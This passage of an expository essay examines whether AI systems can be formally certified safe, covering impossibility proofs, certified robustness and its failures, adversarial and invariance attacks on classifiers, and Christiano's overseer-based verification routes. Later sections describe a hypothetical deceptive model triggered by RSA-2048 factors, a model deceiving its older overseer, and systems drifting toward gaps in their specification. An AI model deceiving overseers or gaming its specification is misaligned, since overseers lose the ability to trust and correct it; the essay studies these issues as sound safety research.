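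If the refusals were mistaken, the user could have cut the square into smaller pieces and certified each one. In the earlier example with two inputs, the interval method gave a lower bound of −0.1 at ε = 0.1 and so failed to certify a network that was in fact robust. If we cut the square into nine equal squares and bound each separately, the lowest of the nine lower bounds is about 0.03, which certifies the network. But the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Cutting each side into three gives nine pieces for two inputs and about 10^374 for the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit. This is the growth in computation that NP-completeness leads us to expect, and it is unrelated to any shortage of queries.

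### Self-modification and error rates

Real computers are finite, so Rice's theorem doesn't rule out checking one exhaustively. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) grants that this is possible for any one fixed system, though it may take far too long. Chess, for example, is finite, but nobody can search its roughly 10^44 positions. The paper objects that a certificate for one system doesn't extend to all finite systems. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can even list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure.

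Gumbau Mezquita argues that this matters because a general AI would rewrite itself. If a fixed rule turns each version of a system into the next, and turns some safe versions into unsafe ones, then under fairly mild conditions no algorithm can determine, for every possible version, whether the next change will preserve its safety status. The proof again uses Rice's theorem, applied to staying safe instead of being safe. Adding a second AI to supervise the first doesn't help, because a supervisor able to understand the first system fully would be just as hard to certify. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate.

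That conclusion depends on letting the system change in any way. Engineers could instead install a gate that accepts a new version only if it comes with a proof that it keeps the required property, and otherwise leaves the old version running. If the first version has the property and the system can't alter the gate, every later version has it too. The gate would reject some harmless improvements because nobody had proved them harmless. Gumbau Mezquita discusses a similar method, proof-carrying code, and classes it as a sacrifice of generality. That may be a fair description, but a system restricted in this way could still be very capable.

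*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) gives five separate arguments for impossibility. The verification argument is related to Katz and colleagues' theorem. Yao constructs a system that acts safely on an input exactly when a given logical formula is true for that input. Proving the system perfectly safe therefore means proving that the formula is always true, which is a coNP-complete problem.

Yao says that the result also holds for "ε-robustness", which allows a system to make a few errors. In most of the paper, ε is the share of inputs on which the system acts unsafely, though one definition uses it for the radius of a perturbation ball. If each input consists of m yes-or-no values, there are 2^m possible inputs, so an imperfect system errs on at least one in 2^m. The hardness proof works only if the permitted error rate is smaller than that, which means no errors are allowed.

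Yao expects society to demand an error rate below one in a billion from powerful systems, and says that this falls in the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. But the proof covers only error rates below 1/2^m, and one in a billion is that small only if m is 29 or less. When m is 29, there are about 540 million possible inputs, few enough for a computer to try them all. When m is 100, the proof covers only error rates below about one in 10^30. Random testing can give some assurance about larger error rates. For example, three billion random inputs without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about one in a billion, as long as future inputs come from the same source.

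Yao has a reasonable answer to that last condition. A capable AI, or someone attacking it, may seek out the rare inputs that random testing misses, so the system should be judged by its worst case. But then the requirement is that it make no errors within some set of inputs, and Katz and colleagues proved that particular networks meet requirements of this kind.

A second attempt to extend the results to imperfect systems fails outright. Yao claims that if perfectly safe systems make up a vanishing share of all possible systems, then so do systems with a small permitted error. The proof treats the systems with an error of at most ε as a subset of those with a smaller error, when the reverse is true. In Agarwal's example, only θ = 0 gives the output 1 on essentially every input, and a single point is a vanishing share of the line. But if a 5% error rate is acceptable, every θ up to 0.05 is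 good enough, and that is a twentieth of all the systems. Yao's own sample of 50,000 random policies contained about 186 that met a 1% limit.

The most recent of these papers, Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), is more cautious about the mathematics. Großmann cites Katz and colleagues, Agarwal, and Yao, but notes that their results concern the worst case and don't imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. Großmann uses them only to doubt that a general procedure could certify alignment in open-ended use. As further grounds for doubt, Großmann argues that rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times, and that well-behaved agents can behave badly as a group. The second point would hold even if each agent had a perfect certificate, so it limits how useful a certificate would be but doesn't show that nobody could obtain one.

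### Arbitrary systems and particular ones

In this debate, "general" can refer to all systems or to all inputs. Rice's theorem and the NP-completeness result concern one procedure that must work for all systems, whereas a certificate establishes how one system behaves on all inputs in a set. A theorem that rules out the universal procedure therefore leaves open whether any particular system has a certificate.

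CSER made this point against Alfonseca and colleagues with an analogy from mathematics. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, engineers need to understand only the program they are about to use, not predict what every possible program will do, and they can write that program so that it is easier to understand.

Programmers depend every day on checkers that are sound and fast but incomplete. Many programming languages come with a checker that rejects any program that might add a number to a word. Rice's theorem implies that no checker can identify exactly the programs that would do this when run, so this one also rejects some that wouldn't, such as a program whose faulty line never runs. The programmer then rewrites the line.

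Certified robustness works the same way. A verifier may fail to issue a certificate, and engineers then train the network so that this happens less often. Gowal and colleagues did this by training networks with interval bounds. Verification was still NP-complete for networks like theirs, but that didn't stop them because they only needed a verifier that worked on the networks they trained.

Both of Agarwal's barriers allow a verifier that is sound and tractable but incomplete, since they rule out only having soundness, completeness and tractability together. Such a verifier may fail to certify a good system, which a company might then have to scrap or spend months retraining. But a false certificate is the dangerous error, and neither barrier forces a verifier to issue one.

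Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the distinction between arbitrary and particular programs. They assumed that a superintelligent machine might run arbitrary programs as part of its work, so proving the machine safe would mean proving all those programs safe. CSER replied that engineers could build the AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs. That reply was easier to defend in 2021 than it is now, because AI agents spend much of their time writing and running programs, and a ban would remove a large part of their value. Dougherty proposes a milder restriction, in which an AI may act only through code that it has proved correct. This would let an agent run new programs without letting it run arbitrary ones.

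### Whether a useful system would have a short certificate

The reply about particular programs shows that no theorem rules out a certificate for a given AI system, but it gives no reason to expect such a certificate. CSER concedes that AI programs can be complex and hard to predict in practice, which it describes as a great potential source of risk.

Complexity theory makes the worry more precise. Suppose every ReLU network with a certain property had a proof of it short enough to check quickly. Then checking a proof that no violation exists would be no harder than checking a violation, and the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal. Most complexity theorists think they are not. If they are right, then under any proof system, some networks have the property but no short proof of it. A sound verifier would either fail to certify those networks or take impractically long to do so.

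Those networks might all be contrived ones that hide logical puzzles in their weights, or they might include the most useful systems anyone will ever train. Nobody has proved which is true, and the evidence from classifiers is mixed. Training for certification reduces accuracy only slightly on handwritten digits. On photographs, Hu and colleagues' network, with its built-in guarantee, is still much less accurate than networks trained without one. Better methods may close part of that gap, but some of it may be unavoidable in networks that are easy to verify.

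Certifying a general-purpose system could require giving up more, because a proof about its behaviour may have to include facts about the problems it solves. Suppose we want to prove that an AI that answers mathematical questions never calls a false statement true. If it answers from whatever its network has learned, the proof would have to show that the learned methods are right for every statement it might meet, which could be as hard as the mathematics itself. If it calls a statement true only after a separate program has checked a proof, the property follows from the correctness of that program. This second design is easy to certify, but the AI can't call a statement true without finding a proof, even when it would have guessed correctly.

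Designers can sometimes arrange things this way, and a powerful but unverified network may then perform most of the task. They need to find such an arrangement for each property they care about, and the impossibility papers are right that no general method will produce one.

### Machine-written proofs

A sceptic can no longer object, as one could in 2018, that proofs take too much labour even where they exist. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, states that the points where a certain function equals zero all lie on a single line, apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it that month with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks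 every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release, as they report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

Nobody had to certify Claude before trusting the Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, because a computer can check a proof regardless of where it came from. Even an AI with bad intentions could supply a proof without making the result less trustworthy. Length is also less of an obstacle than it used to be. The first version had 17 million lines, which would once have made it useless as a certificate because no person could read it. A short proof may also exist even when the first one is long, and in this case a version of 76,000 lines followed within five days. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein checked both versions by computer and confirmed them in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*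 (November 2026).

Better proof-finding should shrink the set of systems that verifiers reject only because nobody has found a proof. It might also make it practical to require a proof for each new version of a self-modifying system, since a machine could write the proof. But it can't produce a short proof where none exists, and Claude can't search through 2^300 cases any more than anyone else can. So the worst-case theorems still hold, though people may be able to certify much more in practice.

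A proof checker also can't tell whether the definitions are sensible. Yao reported that a Lean version of *The Alignment Trap* was in progress. Lean would have rejected the step that gets the subsets backwards, but it would have accepted any definition of "safe" that Yao wrote.

Machine-written proofs help with complexity, one of Christiano's two obstacles, but not with the other, specification. Specification wasn't a problem for the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians had agreed for 167 years on what it said. They could compare the short formal statement with the one they knew before trusting the millions of lines of proof beneath it. Someone who asked the AI that wrote that proof to prove that a system is aligned would first have to state formally what "aligned" means.

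## Does a valid certificate guarantee what people wanted?

Researchers wanted image classifiers that small alterations cannot fool. They expressed this as a condition on perturbation balls and obtained valid proofs that networks met it. Because people can judge a picture at a glance, researchers could then check whether the certified networks had the robustness they wanted.

### Digits that change inside the ball

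An ordinary adversarial example changes the network's label but not what a person sees. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) defined the opposite, an invariance adversarial example, in which a person sees something different but the network's answer stays the same. For example, someone might redraw a 3 until everyone reads it as a 5, while the network wrongly still answers 3.

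A robustness certificate does not protect against this. If the redrawn digit lies inside the ball, the certificate guarantees the mistake, because it proves that the network gives the original label to every picture in the ball.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) looked for such pictures among the MNIST digits. The researchers wrote a program to alter 100 random test digits. For each one, it tried small rotations, shifts and changes of size on training digits of other classes, and picked a version that was already close to the test digit. It then moved every pixel of the test digit towards that version, as far as ε allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the same limit.

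Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. Everyone gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% agreed on the other two. Tramèr and colleagues counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of people gave the altered digit the same new label.

| How the digit was altered | Largest change per pixel (ε) | Share of digits that people relabelled |
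|---|---|---|
| By the program | 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand | 0.3 | 26% |
| By the program | 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand | 0.4 | 88% |

They gave the ε = 0.4 pictures to a network that Zhang and colleagues had published the year before, with a proof that its accuracy on the MNIST test digits would be at least 87% under any attack within that limit. On the program's 100 pictures, the network kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 hand-made pictures, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about the same as random guessing among ten digits.

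The proof is correct, but in it an answer is right if it matches the digit's original label. For many of the altered pictures, people no longer accepted that label.

In hindsight, the high certified accuracy was a warning sign. People relabelled 44 of the 50 hand-made digits, so a classifier that always agreed with people would change its answer somewhere in the ball around each of those 44. A sound verifier could therefore certify it on at most six of the 50, or 12%. A network can reach 87% at ε = 0.4 only by misclassifying many pictures close to the test digits.

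### How a network earns such a certificate

Pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white. At ε = 0.4, an attacker can lighten a black pixel to 0.4 or darken a white one to 0.6, which is enough to draw a visible grey stroke or fade an existing one. At ε = 0.5 the requirement would be absurd, because the ball around every digit would contain the same uniform grey picture.

A classifier can still easily ignore changes of 0.4. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes one that first turns every pixel above 0.5 white and every other pixel black. MNIST digits are already almost pure black and white, so this step undoes most changes smaller than 0.5. It also erases grey strokes that people can see, so a picture they read as a 4 can come out identical to one they read as a 1.

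Networks trained to be robust made similar errors. Tramèr and colleagues tested several networks on the pictures that people had relabelled. At ε = 0.3, an undefended network's labels matched people's on 33% of the pictures, and the labels of a network trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 matched on none. These figures come from only 21 pictures. But when Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks against larger and larger changes, agreement with people's labels fell as the limit rose, and even limits below 0.1 reduced it somewhat. The undefended network isn't safe either, because standard attacks at ε = 0.3 reduce its accuracy to zero.

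They use a made-up task to explain why test scores don't reveal the problem. Suppose each input is a pair of numbers. The first is 0.5 for class A and −0.5 for class B, and people define the class by its sign. The second is 1 or −1, and in the data researchers happened to collect, it has the same sign as the first 99% of the time.

A classifier that uses only the second number is right on 99% of the test set. No change smaller than 1 can alter its output, so it has a certified accuracy of 99% at ε = 0.99. But lowering the first number from 0.5 to −0.1, a change of 0.6, changes the correct answer from A to B, and the classifier still outputs A. A classifier that used the first number would be right on every input but could not be certified beyond 0.5, so choosing between the two by certified radius would select the wrong one.

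In MNIST, the count of bright pixels is one feature like that second number. It helps to predict whether a digit is an 8, and still does so after changes of 0.4, though nobody would define an 8 that way. Tramèr and colleagues think such shortcuts work because MNIST contains only tidy, centred digits. When they also trained networks on rotated and shifted digits, the networks agreed with people more, but those trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended one.

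The theorem of Mangal and colleagues, which lets researchers infer real accuracy under attack from certified accuracy, assumes that altering a natural picture by up to ε never changes its true label. At ε = 0.4 this assumption is false. Researchers can check the theorem's other assumption, that natural pictures with different labels lie far apart, by measuring distances within a dataset. Checking the assumption about labels requires making altered pictures and showing them to people, because the pictures that violate it are not in the dataset.

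### A distance that matches human judgement

Straight-line distance tracks meaning badly, so one might look for a better measure. Tramèr and colleagues give an example from ImageNet in which somebody replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple. The straight-line size of that change is 19, and random noise of the same size is imperceptible. If a classifier's label has to stay the same under every change of that size, it has to stay the same when the pineapple replaces the goldfinch. This doesn't discredit the certificates from randomized smoothing, which can't cover a radius much above 4 even with noise of strength 1.

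A better distance would put every picture of a goldfinch closer to other goldfinches than to any pineapple. To make this precise, Tramèr and colleagues use the idea of an oracle, the source of the right answer for any input, which here means human judgement. A distance is aligned with the oracle if it meets the following condition for all pictures x, x1 and x2:

if x and x1 have the same right label and x2 has a different one, then dist(x, x1) < dist(x, x2).

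Their Lemma 4 states that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a classifier that is always right. Suppose someone had the distance for handwritten digits. They could keep one labelled example of each digit and give any new picture the label of its nearest example. If the new picture is a 7, only the example 7 shares its label, so the condition guarantees that that example is nearest. This classifier would never make a mistake. Conversely, someone with a perfect classifier could define the distance as 0 between pictures with the same label and 1 between all others, which meets the condition.

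The lemma is only a limited obstacle to certification, because it concerns a distance that is right about every pair of pictures, while a robustness certificate needs only a small region around each natural picture in which the label stays the same. The lemma does rule out an easy formula for a region that contains exactly the pictures people would call pandas. Such a formula would already be a perfect panda detector, so anyone who had it would not need to train a network and verify it.

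The same reasoning applies to actions. Suppose someone had a formula for the difference between two actions that always put acceptable actions nearer to one another than to any unacceptable one. They could then judge any action an AI might take by comparing it with one acceptable example and one unacceptable one. We should therefore expect this formula to be as hard to find as a perfect judge of conduct. It might still be easier to find than a well-behaved AI, because people can often recognise a bad plan without being able to devise a good one. Classifying pictures offers no such advantage, because judging the label is the whole task.

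Using a second network to measure similarity would not help much. Mangal and colleagues point out that an attacker could fool the classifier and the second network at once, so a certificate that relied on the second network would be unsound.

### The defence of small balls

Mangal and colleagues agree that nobody can specify similarity of meaning in a form that a verifier could use, but they defend norm-bounded certificates, which cover changes up to a set size, as a minimum requirement. If a change is too small for people to notice, the right label can't have changed, so a network that changes its answer must be wrong about either the original picture or the altered one. A network that keeps its answer may still be wrong. If a change is noticeable and alters the meaning, Mangal and colleagues see no reason to expect the same answer, so on their view ε = 0.4 was a bad choice of limit.

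They also see robustness as a sign that a network relies on sensible features. Their example is a network that mistakes a cat for a dog because there is a tennis ball in the picture. If an adversarial perturbation that means nothing to people changes the label, the network is relying on something equally irrelevant. This argument is fair when ε is small but fails when ε is large, because a large ε favours networks that count bright pixels, which is no more sensible a way to recognise an 8 than looking for a tennis ball is to recognise a dog.

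On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the ball usually allows each pixel to change by up to 8/255, or about 0.03. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a trial in which people tried to spot altered pictures. They did badly when the changes were very small, but spotted most of the pictures altered by 4/255 or more and over 80% of those altered by 8/255. Changes at the usual limit are therefore usually perceptible. This alone doesn't undermine the certificate, because a person who sees that a photograph of a horse has been altered can still call it a horse.

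But people sometimes do see something different in an altered picture. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network that kept the right label on 73.71% of CIFAR-10 test pictures under a strong set of attacks at 8/255. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled it. They concluded that 727 of these no longer fitted their original label. For 39% of the 727, most of the people chose the same label as the network, because the picture now clearly showed something else.

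That 39% is about 280 pictures, or nearly 3% of the test set. A network with a certified accuracy of 100% at this limit would have to give all of them a label that most people reject. No network comes close to 100%, so this has little practical effect for now. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score about 90% on the whole altered test set, and their projections for ever larger networks also level off near 90%. The human estimate is rough because it comes from three people and assumes they would have been right about every picture that the network got right.

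Tramèr and colleagues predicted in 2020 that the problem would reach other kinds of images once researchers could train strongly robust networks for them. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) supports this prediction. It used networks trained to be robust to find small changes to natural images that strongly alter the category people see. Ordinary networks did not lead to such changes, probably because meaningless noise is enough to fool them, while fooling a robust network requires meaningful changes to the image. The specification's faults therefore become visible only after networks get good at satisfying it.

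Training on both ordinary and invariance-based adversarial examples can reduce the conflict. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) started with an MNIST network that matched people's labels on 80% of the hand-made pictures from 2020 but failed completely against ordinary attacks at ε = 0.3. Training against those attacks alone raised its accuracy under them to 88.9% but cut its agreement with people to 57.9%. Training on both kinds of example gave 79% accuracy under ordinary attacks and 71% agreement with people. These figures come from tests against particular attacks, so they don't certify robustness.

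This repair relied on ten volunteers, who labelled the 500 invariance examples used in the training. When Rauter and colleagues instead retrained the ordinary network with the program's labels, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9%. The volunteers' labels improved the network, but the researchers still had no better formula for what people see.

### Valid certificates for wrong labels

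A network may give the same wrong label to every input in a ball, even when the ball is so small that the right label never changes. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, showed that attackers can cause this. They altered photographs by more than the certified radius, but smoothly enough that the results still looked natural. A network with randomized smoothing then gave the altered photographs wrong labels with valid certificates. In one case, it labeled a black swan as a hook and certified that label with a large radius.

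On CIFAR-10, with noise of strength σ = 0.5, the altered pictures had a mean certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for natural pictures. By Cohen and colleagues' formula, a radius of 0.65 means that about 90% of the noisy copies get the same label, and a radius of 0.47 means that about 83% do. So the network's wrong answers had stronger certificates, on average, than its answers on natural pictures. On ImageNet, at the same noise strength, the reverse was true, with a mean radius of 0.38 for the altered pictures and 0.61 for the natural ones. A user therefore can't rely on the size of the radius to tell altered pictures from natural ones.

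Ghiasi and colleagues accept that these certificates are technically correct. The attacker simply started from outside the radius.

Cullen and colleagues state a theorem that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest change of class, whether the current class is right or wrong. Their example is a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same class a probability of 0.75. Cohen and colleagues' formula, with σ = 0.5, would give every possible picture a certified radius of about 0.34.

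Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only predictions that match the correct labels in a test set. But a hospital doesn't have correct labels for new scans, which is why it wants a classifier.

Cullen and colleagues conclude that users get reliable information only when a certificate is absent, and they worry that certification may amount to "security theater". This is a little overstated, since they accept that if the attacker can't exceed ε, the certificate proves the attack had no effect on the label. Mangal and colleagues also cite evidence that networks trained for robustness tend to be more accurate on the inputs where they are robust. When nobody is attacking, a certificate may therefore be some evidence that the label is right, though not a guarantee.

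A certificate can also fall short because of the distance it uses. Cullen and colleagues calculate how much a certificate in one distance covers in another. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. If an attacker can change all of them at once, a certificate with a straight-line radius of 0.65 covers changes to each value of only 0.65 divided by the square root of 3,072, or about 0.012. That is about 3/255, well below the usual limit of 8/255.

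### Errors in the certifier

All these certificates were valid, but a faulty program can issue false ones. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found the certifier errors that Brau and colleagues describe. The program had certified one network on nearly all of the 10,000 MNIST test digits, but Tobler and colleagues produced adversarial examples within the stated radius for 8,682 of the certified digits. Three members of Mangal's team had developed that certifier, so mathematical expertise was evidently not enough to prevent the errors.

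The certifier has to calculate how fast a network's output can change. To avoid dividing by zero, the program added a tiny constant at each step. In layers with very small weights, the constant was larger than the number it was added to, so the result was too low. In a toy network where one layer's true rate was 0.00001, the program calculated about 0.0000094, which made the certified radius about 6% too large. Another error made the program certify any input for which all the labels had equal scores, at any radius, even though the slightest change to such an input may give one label the highest score. Rounding could also make the program calculate a rate of zero.

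Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with tools for proving that code meets its specification. At a radius of 0.3, the replacement certified nearly as many test digits for one network as the unverified program did (95.74% compared with 95.76%). One gap remains, because the proof treats the network's arithmetic as exact, while real networks round their numbers.

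More proof was the right remedy here, because the program's errors departed from a definition of robustness that everyone accepted. But the certificate that Tramèr and colleagues examined met the definition perfectly. Better code would not have helped, because the definition itself didn't match human judgement, which nobody has written down.

### From images to alignment

A certificate can be valid for a wrong label because robustness requires only that a network's answers agree with one another. A proof that an AI agent always acts consistently would have the same weakness. But a specification can also state which outputs or outcomes are acceptable. The vaccine store's specification sets a temperature limit, so a controller that steadily keeps the store at 12 °C can't get a certificate. A certificate of alignment could avoid this weakness if its specification described good behaviour and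 not just consistent behaviour.

The relabelled digits are a more serious warning for alignment, because any formal substitute for human judgement can disagree with it somewhere. For images, researchers can respond by making the ball smaller, though the certificate then covers fewer pictures. Agent developers can also make narrower claims, such as that no traffic leaves a test network. But they have no number like ε that they can lower until everyone agrees the right answer stays the same, because a single added line can reverse what an agent should do.

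Training can also push a system towards the places where specification and judgement disagree. Engineers trained the certified digit reader to earn certificates, and features that ignore visible strokes help it do so. It therefore came to exploit the gap between the ball and what people see, though nobody designed it to. Engineers who train an AI to satisfy a formal specification of alignment should expect something similar, and a more capable system would have more ways to meet the specification without doing what people wanted. The problem may not show up in normal use. The robust networks that Tramèr and colleagues compared with the ordinary one still agreed with people on 99% of unaltered digits, but failed on pictures that nobody had drawn before. This matters for alignment because it has to hold in untested situations.

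People therefore still have to test the specification, even when they have a certificate. Random samples from the ball would have been a poor test of the digit specification, since random noise rarely turns a 3 into a 5. Tramèr and colleagues had to search for counterexamples, and a failed search would not have proved that none existed.

This test was easy to run on digits, because people could judge each one at a glance and almost always agreed. Judging whether an agent behaved well can mean reading a very long transcript, and Anthropic's change of verdict on the 2026 incidents suggests that even careful judges may get it wrong the first time.

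## Can a specification of alignment be obtained?

The people who labelled the altered digits hardly ever disagreed about the ordinary ones, though nobody had told them what makes a 3 a 3. Their judgement was a good oracle even though nobody could turn it into a formula. Similarly, the overseers of an AI system may be able to recognise a terrible mistake without being able to define good behaviour. If a verifier could use that ability, nobody would have to write the specification.

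Paul Christiano sketched three ways of doing this in 2018. He thought none of them was satisfactory alone, and he was writing as an outsider to verification research. All three need an overseer who can look at an input and the system's output and tell whether the output is catastrophic. Christiano wanted this overseer to be considerably smarter than the system. The goal is a system that never produces an output the overseer would call catastrophic.

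### A slow model of the overseer

A verifier can't prove theorems about a person, so engineers would first train a model S to predict the overseer's verdicts. Given an input x and an output y, S answers "acceptable" or "catastrophic". If F is the model that will do the actual work, the property to prove is

for all x, S(x, F(x)) = acceptable.

This is a proper specification, because S is a program. S can be slow, because it doesn't have to run once F is in use. It could spend an hour judging something F does in a second. Verification would then give a fast model the reliability of a slow one.

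Christiano admits that this moves the problem to S. Suppose F is an AI that handles refunds. The overseer's rule is that a refund may not exceed the price paid and that any refund over £200 needs a manager's approval. S is trained only on purchases under £200, so it learns only the first half of the rule. F always refunds the full price without asking a manager. S accepts this for every possible purchase, so the certificate is valid, but the overseer would have stopped an unapproved £5,000 refund.

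This is the objection Rohin Shah raised about extending the overseer's judgement to every input. Engineers can collect more verdicts, but then they are testing S, with all the limits of testing. They still gain something, because they can study S for as long as they like and reuse it for the next F. But they can't expect S to be flawless, because it serves a similar purpose to a distance that always matches human judgement, which Tramèr and colleagues' Lemma 4 shows would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. If engineers also train F to earn the certificate, F will drift towards S's mistakes, as the certified digit reader drifted towards features unaffected by visible strokes.

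Shah's other objection was that consulting a slow specification takes a lot of compute. Christiano replied that a fast one wouldn't help much, since the verifier has to analyze F anyway. If S takes somewhat more compute than F, verification takes somewhat more compute. Shah then restated his objection as a ratio, saying he expected a worst-case guarantee to need orders of magnitude more queries than training does, and the ratio to grow as the environment gets more complex. He later accepted that this isn't always true.

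"Somewhat more expensive" looks optimistic for exact verifiers, though. If F and S have n ReLUs each, adding S may square the number of combinations of ReLU states the verifier faces, from 2^n to 2^(2n). Reluplex needed only a tiny fraction of the possible cases on its aircraft networks, so the worst case may not arise. But Christiano's route works best when S is much bigger and slower than F, which is when S would add the most computation.

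### A chain of overseers

The second route tries to build an overseer smarter than any one person. It relies on what Christiano calls amplification, in which a person facing a hard question splits it into easier ones, hands those to copies of an AI assistant, and combines the answers. The person and the assistants together can do more than either could alone. The chain goes like this:

1. Form a trusted model of the person, H, and a trusted first assistant.
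2. Combine H with copies of the assistant. This combination is a program made of trusted parts, so it can serve as the specification for the next assistant.
3. Train a faster, more capable assistant, and prove that the combination would accept everything it does.
4. Give H copies of the new assistant and go back to step 2.

Each round uses the previous round's system, run slowly, as its specification, so nobody has to state what good behaviour means for the most capable system in the chain. Shah's objection about extrapolation then applies mainly at step 1, where the engineers need a model of H that correctly predicts answers to questions the real person was never asked.

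Christiano doesn't claim to have solved step 1, but he thinks it may be easier than the original problem. Engineers could restrict it to a small range of questions or use a weaker model. They might also remove the human and begin from "some explicit simple core of reasoning", though he doesn't say what that core would contain. Critics of his wider research programme expect a trained model of a person to match the person in most cases and behave strangely in the rest. They don't see how to build a large, trustworthy system out of such models.

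Proof is attractive here because errors would otherwise multiply. If the assistants answer ten questions in each round, and one bad answer can spoil the result, the error rate could grow about tenfold per round, from one in a million to nearly one in ten after five rounds. If the engineers have a real proof at every round, only the initial faults carry forward.

But the chain also assumes that acceptable parts make an acceptable whole. Ten assistants might each answer a harmless question, and their answers together might form a plan for a cyberattack. H is supposed to notice this when combining the answers, so the model of H has to be good at spotting harmful combinations as well as harmful answers.

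A further difficulty is that an overseer consisting largely of copies of the model it oversees will be misaligned if the model is. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a post written at OpenAI with guidance from Christiano, calls this the recursion problem. The post suggests building the overseer from an older version of the model that people still trust. That overseer would search the saved versions for the point where bad behaviour first appeared, halving the range each time, and training would restart from just before it. With a thousand saved versions, the search takes about ten checks. The method fails if the model learns to deceive the older version before the next round of checks.

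### Making the attacker's job easier

Christiano's third route does not use an explicit specification. It starts from a contest in which an attacker looks for an input that makes the system behave badly, and a defender tries to show that no such input exists. The most direct defence is to list every possible input with evidence that the system handles it well. That list is far too long to write, so verifiers shorten it by assuming that the attacker is stronger than any real one could be.

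Interval arithmetic works this way. In the worked example with two inputs, the calculation in effect allowed an attacker to give x1 two different values at once. If an attacker with that extra freedom can't make the score negative, no real attacker can, and checking this takes only a few sums.

Christiano proposes that engineers start with a catastrophe-checker, which might be a person or a model of one, and extend it to also judge situations that are impossible or only partly described. They would then train an attacker to search these situations for catastrophes. He warns that if the attacker found none, the result would have "a subtle statistical interpretation" and would not be a traditional certificate.

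For the small network, extending the checker was trivial, because a negative score is a failure whatever input produced it. It is much less clear how to judge an agent's action in a situation that could never occur. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* avoids some of this difficulty by letting the attacker describe a situation without producing it. Its example is a deceptive model that behaves well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody was known to have factored. No attacker could construct that input during training, but somebody might publish the factors later, while the model is in use. An attacker who only has to describe the input can write "a message containing the factors of RSA-2048" and ask what the model would do.

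The attacker can't be allowed to describe any situation at all, because "an input that makes the model want to kill everyone" would count against even a very good model. The post therefore scores each description by multiplying the probability that the situation comes up in use by the probability that the model then behaves unacceptably. If the situation had a one in a thousand chance of coming up, and the model had an even chance of misbehaving in it, the description would score one in two thousand.

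Somebody still has to estimate that even chance without running the model on such an input. This requires looking inside the model, and the post concludes that the approach depends on transparency. Its hardest condition is that a competitive model must exist whose good behaviour an overseer can confirm. It also assumes that the line between acceptable and unacceptable actions is clear enough for a model to learn. This is easier to meet than a full definition of alignment, because honest mistakes and doing nothing both count as acceptable. However, the checker's criterion for "unacceptable" is still a specification, even if nobody wrote it down.

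### Estimating catastrophe from a model's weights

The closest current work to the third route comes from ARC, the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* imagines an AI engineering assistant that must never propose anything like a doomsday device, and assumes that someone can build a detector, C, that recognises such proposals. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* then states the task formally. Given a model M and a distribution D of inputs, estimate

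Pr(C(M(x)) = 1) for x drawn from D,

even when this probability is too small to show up in random tests. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study a version with the simplest possible detector, which checks whether the model's output is one particular token. Nobody can disagree about whether a token appeared, so this version isolates the problem of estimation. The result is an estimate, which may be too low, and so it isn't a certificate.

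ARC wants estimators that never assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. One of its researchers, writing in a personal capacity, illustrates this with whole numbers below 2^30, about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If we check 100 numbers and 60 of them score +1, ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 0.2, because it assumes the rest are similar to those 100. ARC's kind of estimator starts from a reason to expect about as many +1s as −1s, and uses the 100 results only as the scores of those 100 numbers. They add 20 to a total that is divided by about a billion, so the estimate stays almost at zero. If the starting assumption is wrong, the estimate can be terrible. ARC's answer is that there must then be some further structure that could be pointed out to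 the estimator.

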